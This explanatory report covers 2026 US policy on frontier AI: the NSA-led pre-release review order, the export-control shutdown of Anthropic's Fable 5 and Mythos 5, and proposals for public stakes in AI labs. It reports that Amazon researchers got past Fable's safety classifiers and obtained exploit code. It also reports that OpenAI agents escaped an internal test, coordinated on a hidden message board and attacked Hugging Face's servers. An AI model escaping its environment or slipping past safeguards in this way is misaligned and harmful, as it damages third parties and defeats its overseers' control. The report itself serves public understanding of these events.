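Whether a model is covered depends on its score on a classified benchmark, a set of tasks that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the benchmark and set the threshold. Ridgeway can't look up the threshold, though officials may share an assessment with it "as appropriate". Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not reach the threshold.

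The NSA director then decides whether to designate the model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and others. Tillipman points out that the order does not require a request from the developer, so the NSA could designate Ridgeway's model even if Ridgeway never called. Ridgeway also has no appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

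If the director designates the model and Ridgeway agrees to take part, Ridgeway might give the government access on 1 October, under conditions meant to protect the company's trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The government can have access for up to 30 days before Ridgeway plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, this period ends when the partners get access, although news reports often describe it as a month before public release. The partner stage has no set length, so Ridgeway might give the model to partners on 31 October and to the public in December.

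Ridgeway and the government choose the partners together. They might pick a large bank, an electricity company and the maker of a common operating system. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Small utilities rarely have staff who could run a frontier model against their own systems, so they will probably benefit mostly from patches that others produce.

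A clearinghouse led by the Treasury is responsible for those patches. If the bank uses Ridgeway's model to find a flaw in widely used payment software, the clearinghouse is supposed to confirm the flaw, rank its urgency and coordinate the repair. It also coordinates scanning so that several organisations don't search the same code. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports of flaws, but did not name any participating company.

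GOLD EAGLE has a weak legal foundation. Companies share information about flaws partly because a 2015 law shields them from liability, but that law keeps coming up for renewal and lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. An official admitted at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The Senate's version of the latest stopgap funding bill extended the protections to 11 December 2026. The stopgap enacted in September runs to the same date, so the liability protections presumably expire then, along with the Defense Production Act.

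Formally, Ridgeway may leave this process at any stage and release its model, because Section 3 of the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### The framework nobody may copy

The order left most of the practical terms to a framework that officials had to design within 60 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and officials finished the framework on time (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a group that included those three companies, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies in the room agreed to the framework, but they could not scan or photograph the document and have since had to work largely from memory.

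People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, during which the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), of 4 August). Officials also told companies to submit versions close to launch.

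Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though it could also mean government employees. Limiting the developer's staff would be a significant restriction, since labs use unreleased models heavily in their own work.

A month later, companies still did not know whom to contact, who would review their models or exactly which models were covered. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean" (Axios, *Scoop*, 9 September 2026). The final text also had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public.

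The White House has given two different reasons for keeping the framework secret. In August an official told Axios that the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, partly on national security grounds. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the government's list, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under an exemption from the freedom of information law that applies only to properly classified material. Either the August official was imprecise, or someone classified all or part of the document. By early November the text was still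 secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

The list includes 28 messages to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The process was therefore running five weeks before the framework existed. Officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so a lab's existing customers may have had the best chance of early access. The government pointed to only one record on the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a 24 May draft of the executive order that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers.

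CAISI has also become less open. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, but the testing continued.

### Is it licensing?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026), writing from the other side of politics, uses the same term in *The Many Open Questions*. Their charge is that a lab can't realistically refuse.

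Tillipman makes the most detailed argument, which is based on procurement. Most agencies cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, so they will rely on the NSA's process. An agency might at first give bidders extra credit for having taken part, and later refuse bids from companies that have not. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud computing, which began as budget-office guidance, became a requirement in practice for selling cloud services to the government and eventually entered federal law. The pressure can also reach labs with no federal contracts, because contractors pass their obligations on to suppliers. The labs had also just watched Anthropic suffer for rejecting the Pentagon's terms, and in his June memorandum, Trump told security agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly defy its AI policies.

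This forecast is plausible, but Tillipman published it in June and cites no contract that already requires participation. Officials' actions that summer provide more direct evidence. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A lab deciding whether to volunteer knows that officials have a compulsory tool and are willing to use it. The partner messages also support this view, although the earliest were sent in the last days of the export controls and may be about those controls.

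Defenders of the order argue first that the labs wanted it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. The labs commented on the draft and won a much shorter review than the one first proposed. Their support is weak evidence that they were free to refuse, because a company that expects pressure anyway has good reason to welcome a mild order and help write it.

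Their better argument is that access before release gives warning. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, attackers will use it as soon as they can buy it. With a few weeks' notice, security agencies can learn what the model can do and defenders can patch the worst flaws. Even De Mooy, a severe critic of the process, accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed other technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

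However, the warning will sometimes come too late. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the outside investigation that Protect Democracy cites, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents running an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch would have missed all of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also cover internal use.

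The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a month with a better hacking tool than anyone else has is useful for both. The order requires conditions on how the government may "use" the models it receives, but these are presumably in the secret framework. A lab could reasonably worry that the NSA will use a model submitted for safety testing in its intelligence work.

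"Licensing" is still too strong a word for the launch, because no known rule lets the reviewers refuse permission and the developer of an open model can skip the process entirely. The word fits the partner stage better, because there the government approves the partners by name. The clearest evidence that a launch doesn't need permission would be a lab releasing a covered model without submitting it and facing no consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

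### Who gains from a secret rulebook

In September, more than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead, accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential.

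The large labs have an advantage in planning. OpenAI knows roughly when to contact the government and what to prepare. A start-up that was not invited in August cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, so it can't promise customers a launch date as confidently. Large labs may also gain a selling point, since a government review will reassure a cautious bank even though the NSA's designation is a warning.

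But the review also delays the leading companies' releases, while companies below the threshold can launch at once. Frontier labs release new models every few weeks or months, so a 30-day wait is a large part of the time a model stays ahead of its competitors. Open developers can also launch at once, but they disagree about whether exclusion from the review helps them. Some expect fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will move to closed models that seem to have official approval.

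The process excludes open models, which limits how much security it can provide. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open models that are not far behind the best American models, and the US government has no way to make them delay a release. The process therefore gives American defenders a head start only until an open model has the same capabilities.

Early access is valuable to the partners as well. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had it, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A bank with early access can fix its systems before its competitors know there is a problem. This advantage may be justified if the bank is vital to the economy, but without published criteria its competitors cannot tell whether it was chosen for its importance or its connections.

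Very little of this secrecy looks necessary. The test questions should stay classified, as Tillipman agrees, because labs that had seen them could train their models to do well or badly on the test. But the general rules need not be secret. De Mooy notes that American export controls on encryption long stated publicly which key lengths needed a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. Officials could similarly publish the types of hacking ability that trigger a review, how long each review took and how it ended.

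### What a mandatory system would need

Trump could not turn this process into a licensing system just by removing the word "voluntary" from the order, because an executive order can impose duties on companies only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to demand information, but the authority to do that is a weak basis for blocking a model's release. Export control powers are broader, but they were written to govern foreign access.

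Congress could create a licensing system under its power over interstate commerce, but the First Amendment would limit its design. Courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short, fixed period, put the burden of proof on them and required prompt review by a judge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption source code, though the court later withdrew that opinion.

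No court has settled whether model weights count as speech. The analogy to source code is imperfect because nobody reads billions of weights the way people read code. A lab selling access to a model on its own servers looks more like an ordinary service business, while a researcher who posts weights online looks more like a publisher. A mandatory system would therefore be most vulnerable in court when applied to open models, which the August framework leaves out.

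The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, does not require routine approval. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system that differs from Trump's in almost every part.

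| | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified score for hacking ability | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Lead official | NSA director | New under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Inspection | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Licensed private auditors with access at any time, for the largest developers |
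| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders lasting 45 days, or 90 days after a full written finding |
| Appeal | None | Administrative hearing, then federal court |

An emergency order would require an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, to which a model materially contributes, for instance by helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The commerce secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing and could renew a 90-day order only with a new finding. These requirements are close to the safeguards in *Freedman* and would give the bill a better chance in court than open-ended approval.

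Obernolte and Trahan also want emergency orders to be the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. That leaves a gap, because an official who cited espionage or foreign access instead could presumably still use export controls. The bill would not give the government early access to models, so Trump's voluntary process could continue alongside it.

The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It grew out of a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would write CAISI into law and have it certify the private auditors, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Senators in the previous Congress had proposed something closer to a regulator. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence* bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it never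 became law.

Others want outside examiners to work in the AI labs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes public hazard levels for AI, like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Developers would then know the requirements before they began, which they do not under the present process.

Any of these systems would need many more people who can test frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposal that would make CAISI testing compulsory but let developers launch if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would miss many deadlines, and the compulsory test would then bind developers no more than the voluntary one does.

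## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and no court ruled on whether it had been legal.

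### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fullest account of the affair, explains that the classifiers deliberately refused many harmless requests too, so that anyone who got past them would be more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous.

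Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos. They had approved the company's list of 111 organisations, many overseas, that were to get access, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. If so, the events of launch week may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

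That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the frontier models, including those from other labs. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

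### What happened on 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access to the models by about 10 p.m. The two sides disagree about most of what happened before that.

| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic failed to honour the June executive order and released a model it knew people could jailbreak. | The government explicitly approved Fable's release. |
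| Warning | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model. | Officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details. |
| Response | Amodei refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue. |
| Seriousness | The bypass gave users a working cyber weapon. | Weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws. |

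The administration's version comes mostly from unnamed officials and from a public post by David Sacks, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Anthropic's version comes from its own statements and from people close to the company.

Anthropic's claim of approval is weaker than it looks. The company made it in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but two days earlier a source close to the company had claimed only that Anthropic notified officials several times and that they did not object. On the alleged refusal, nobody disputes that Anthropic played down the finding and left the models running until the letter came. However, closing the gap meant training a new classifier, which no lab could do in 90 minutes. If that deadline was real, Anthropic was offered a choice between a fix and a withdrawal but could only withdraw the models.

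Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. According to Bloomberg's report on his letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required an "individually-validated license" until further notice and threatened criminal and civil penalties. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

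### How a letter turned access into an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers US export controls. Companies ordinarily check published rules to see whether they need a licence to send a product to a given destination. The bureau can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that a particular product or transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide.

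The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, showing a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer in Texas counts as an export to Brazil, because the engineer could rebuild it there. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. By the same reasoning, a French student in Boston who used Fable was receiving an export to France, if using a model counts as receiving its technology.

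Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and many people reached Fable through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned the law firm's clients that a coding tool or an automated agent might pass a foreign employee's request to the model without anyone choosing to do so. Facing possible criminal penalties, Anthropic cut off American users too. Export controls don't let Commerce ban a sale by one American to another, but the nationality rule had the same effect, and it led to the withdrawal officials had been asking for that afternoon.

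The order is legally weakest on whether a user receives any technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that a user does not. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code. The bureau has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The deemed-export rule even excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

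The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) adds that some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build controlled hacking tools. He considers the authority "facially plausible", a more favorable judgment than he gives the Pentagon's blacklisting. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

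Commerce's choice of rules weakened its position. One rule covers military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a British bank. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology, but the same statute also calls for interagency consultation and public notice. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and what would persuade him to lift the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked for answers by 26 June.

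Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The case might have settled some of these questions, but the company dropped it after access returned, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The law is therefore no clearer than before, and Commerce can send another such letter.

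### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no lab knows how to build. On the first night, an official had instead told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks and was outside Anthropic's control.

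Lutnick lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June he dropped it for Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the order had shut out of their company's best models for two weeks. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore returned before Fable 5, but only to users the government had vetted. In the letter making this change, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he removed the requirement entirely for both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

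In between, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon reported, and says it works in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests to Fable now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often, and within days some users were complaining that Fable had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic's tests give the best public evidence of how serious the weakness was. Several less capable models found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the test. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's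 response was disproportionate. Anthropic further reports that CAISI researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the order is difficult to justify on the ground that Fable was badly protected.

The government did win some commitments from Anthropic, which promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand during testing. It also promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing capacity for joint research. Some of this was already happening. Anthropic presents all of it as voluntary, but it made the promises at the end of a negotiation in which the government could keep the company's main product off the market.

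### GPT-5.6 and the choice of recipients

Before the Anthropic dispute was over, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source in the article attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman on 24 June, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

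OpenAI complied on 26 June, giving 20 partners access. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government and that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to Quartz (2026), Altman described a stricter arrangement to his staff, telling them that the government was approving access customer by customer.

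CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

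Ten days later CNBC reported that officials were now choosing which organisations received new models from both labs, through GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had just launched. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as already happening, while Quartz (2026) describes it as a power that the programme would create. Both rely on CNBC's report, so neither independently confirms it. The White House again called participation voluntary. The messages naming cleared partners, which the government later listed in the Protect Democracy lawsuit, support CNBC's report.

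The GPT-5.6 request suggests that Commerce acted against Anthropic out of a real worry about hacking ability at this level. Officials also restrained Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, once it had a comparable model. Many people suspected a vendetta, with reason, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government still treated the two companies very differently, since OpenAI got a request before launch and Anthropic got a threat of prosecution after it.

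### Was the speed justified?

Attackers can use a new technique within a day of learning it, so a government that waits for a full investigation may act too late to prevent harm, such as a hospital losing its records. Amazon was also a credible source, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the company's troubles. Anthropic itself had spent two months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general sale. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps promoting its product as a weapon will eventually find a government that believes it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, Center for American Progress) argues that the arrangement is dangerous, but even it concedes that the action may have been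 legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

All this makes a decent case for a pause of a day or two, but not for eighteen days. The central factual question was whether Fable gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, and testers could start investigating that at once by trying the same task on other models. Anthropic said that same evening that GPT-5.5 could do the task. If so, removing Fable barely hindered criminals, who could use other models, while depriving defenders of a good tool. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, makes the loss to defenders its main criticism.

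The lack of notice and evidence was unfair and also did practical harm. Without a written account of the danger, Anthropic could not know what fix would satisfy Commerce, and other labs could not learn from the case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. There was also little prospect of a quick appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a company can mainly argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. A company with a product off the market also has a strong reason to settle before a judge rules.

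Officials had milder options. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard evaluation process and measures proportionate to the problem. For instance, officials could have let Fable keep running with its hacking-related functions shut off while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

The order's effect on foreign trust is harder to measure. Since July 2025 the administration has run a programme to sell complete packages of American AI to allies, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how this conflicts with an order that cut those allies off overnight. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other countries' products, even inferior ones. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not aimed at Europe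 and that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch". He is probably right about the motive, but a German utility planning its purchases has to care more about whether it could lose the model in five hours than about why. There is little evidence so far that foreign customers left, and the quick restoration of access must have limited the damage.

### Who holds release authority

On paper, labs decide whether to release their models, and the White House was correct that no law required OpenAI to get permission for GPT-5.6. But its denial conflicts with what happened to Anthropic, which needed a licence for eighteen days and got its customers back from an approved list. It also conflicts with what an official told Axios on 13 June, that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Developers still decide for most models, but officials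 have something close to a veto over the few that are best at hacking, though they usually exercise it through requests. Commerce also kept the power to restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Cloud providers have no formal say in this process, but they were involved in almost every stage. Amazon, which found the weakness and reported it, was also an investor in Anthropic, its computing supplier and a Glasswing partner. Anthropic had also promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). A lab cannot easily dismiss a complaint from a company in that position, and officials will take it seriously because Amazon also runs many of their systems.

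Customers can also access models through cloud platforms. Amazon's Bedrock service was one of the ways the 20 GPT-5.6 partners could use that model, and Fable returned first on Anthropic's own platforms and then on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A model can stay available through a cloud service after its developer has withdrawn it, unless the provider cooperates. A government that wanted to stop a model without arguing with the lab could approach the provider instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now helping Anthropic draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale rates a technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the weakness that led to Fable being taken offline would have scored very low on the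 first measure.

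## Public ownership of AI companies: equity stakes and nationalisation

The export order gave officials control over two Anthropic models, although the government owned no shares in the company. In the same month, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both suggested that the public should own part of the AI industry. Soon afterwards, newspapers reported that OpenAI had offered some of its stock. By October, neither the government nor any frontier lab had announced a deal.

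### The proposals

On 5 June, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump about stakes in AI companies. He spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" but gave no percentage or price, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He also said he had spoken to all the big companies about it. Four people told the Washington Examiner that his statement surprised some of the companies (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

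Officials had reportedly discussed putting the shares in "Trump Accounts" (investment accounts for children) or in a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund (eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*). The administration had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In an interview TIME published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the labs. Asked about taking shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

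OpenAI had suggested something similar before Trump did. In April it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give people a direct share in AI's growth, and reports suggested it might donate equity to start the fund, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

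Altman's stated reason is that Americans should share in the gains from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* adds that he may want to please Trump or win government contracts. He may also have been thinking about Sanders, whose bill would take ten times as much.

Sanders introduced that bill, S. 4825, on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply 90 days after the bill became law, and companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations by then. A seven-member commission would manage the fund's shares and vote them. The president would nominate its members from a list that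 Congress supplied, and no more than four could belong to one party. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, partly as direct payments to Americans.

The bill has been in committee since the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

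Some writers on the left want public ownership to go beyond 50%. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the case for this is stronger than most people realise. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) proposes taking the companies without paying for them. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction and its control a question of sovereignty.

A US Senate bill also raises the possibility of nationalisation. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. The department would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The bill lists "potential nationalization" among those options but would not itself nationalise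 anything.

### The Intel stake

Trump's model is the deal he made with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which he described to reporters as "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10 percent of the company". The government agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The money was already due to Intel: $5.7 billion in grants under a 2022 law to support chip factories, and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the government.

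The US government's stake in Intel has risen sharply in value. By May 2026 it was worth more than $50 billion, and Trump said he should have asked for more (Malay Mail (2026), carrying a Reuters report). The government won't realise this profit until it sells. It lost roughly $10 billion on an earlier investment in General Motors, having put in nearly $50 billion during the financial crisis for about 60% of the company (OPB, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*, 2025).

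The government gained very little formal power over Intel. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote as the board recommends except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government.

However, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) also describes warrants that let the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. Intel's shares are now worth several times $20, so selling the factories would cost the other shareholders billions of dollars. The warrants therefore give the government more influence over Intel's biggest strategic decision, whether to keep its factories, than its votes alone would.

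In the same filing, Intel warned investors that foreign governments might treat it differently with the US government as a large shareholder. The company made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. It also warned that a court or a later administration might decide that the deal had been unauthorised.

The government can't get shares in AI labs the same way, because they have no comparable grants for it to convert. According to the American Action Forum, the administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies by using the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and conversions of federal loans. None of these obviously lets it demand shares from a lab that needs no federal money. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no clear legal mechanism for Trump's plan or Sanders's. A lab could still give the government shares, though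 after the events of June it is hard to be sure how voluntary that would be.

### What 5% of a lab would buy

If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $125 to each American. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year would give each person about $6 a year. Altman's plan would yield more if other companies joined or OpenAI grew several times larger, but at present values the payments would not replace anyone's lost wages.

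The power that comes with a 5% stake depends on the terms. Most big American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where an ordinary shareholder can vote and ask to see certain company records for a proper purpose, but can't test an unreleased model or stop a launch. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, so a 5% shareholder could not count on choosing even one.

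A contract can also give a government power over a company without giving it income. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government approved the merger in return for a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad.

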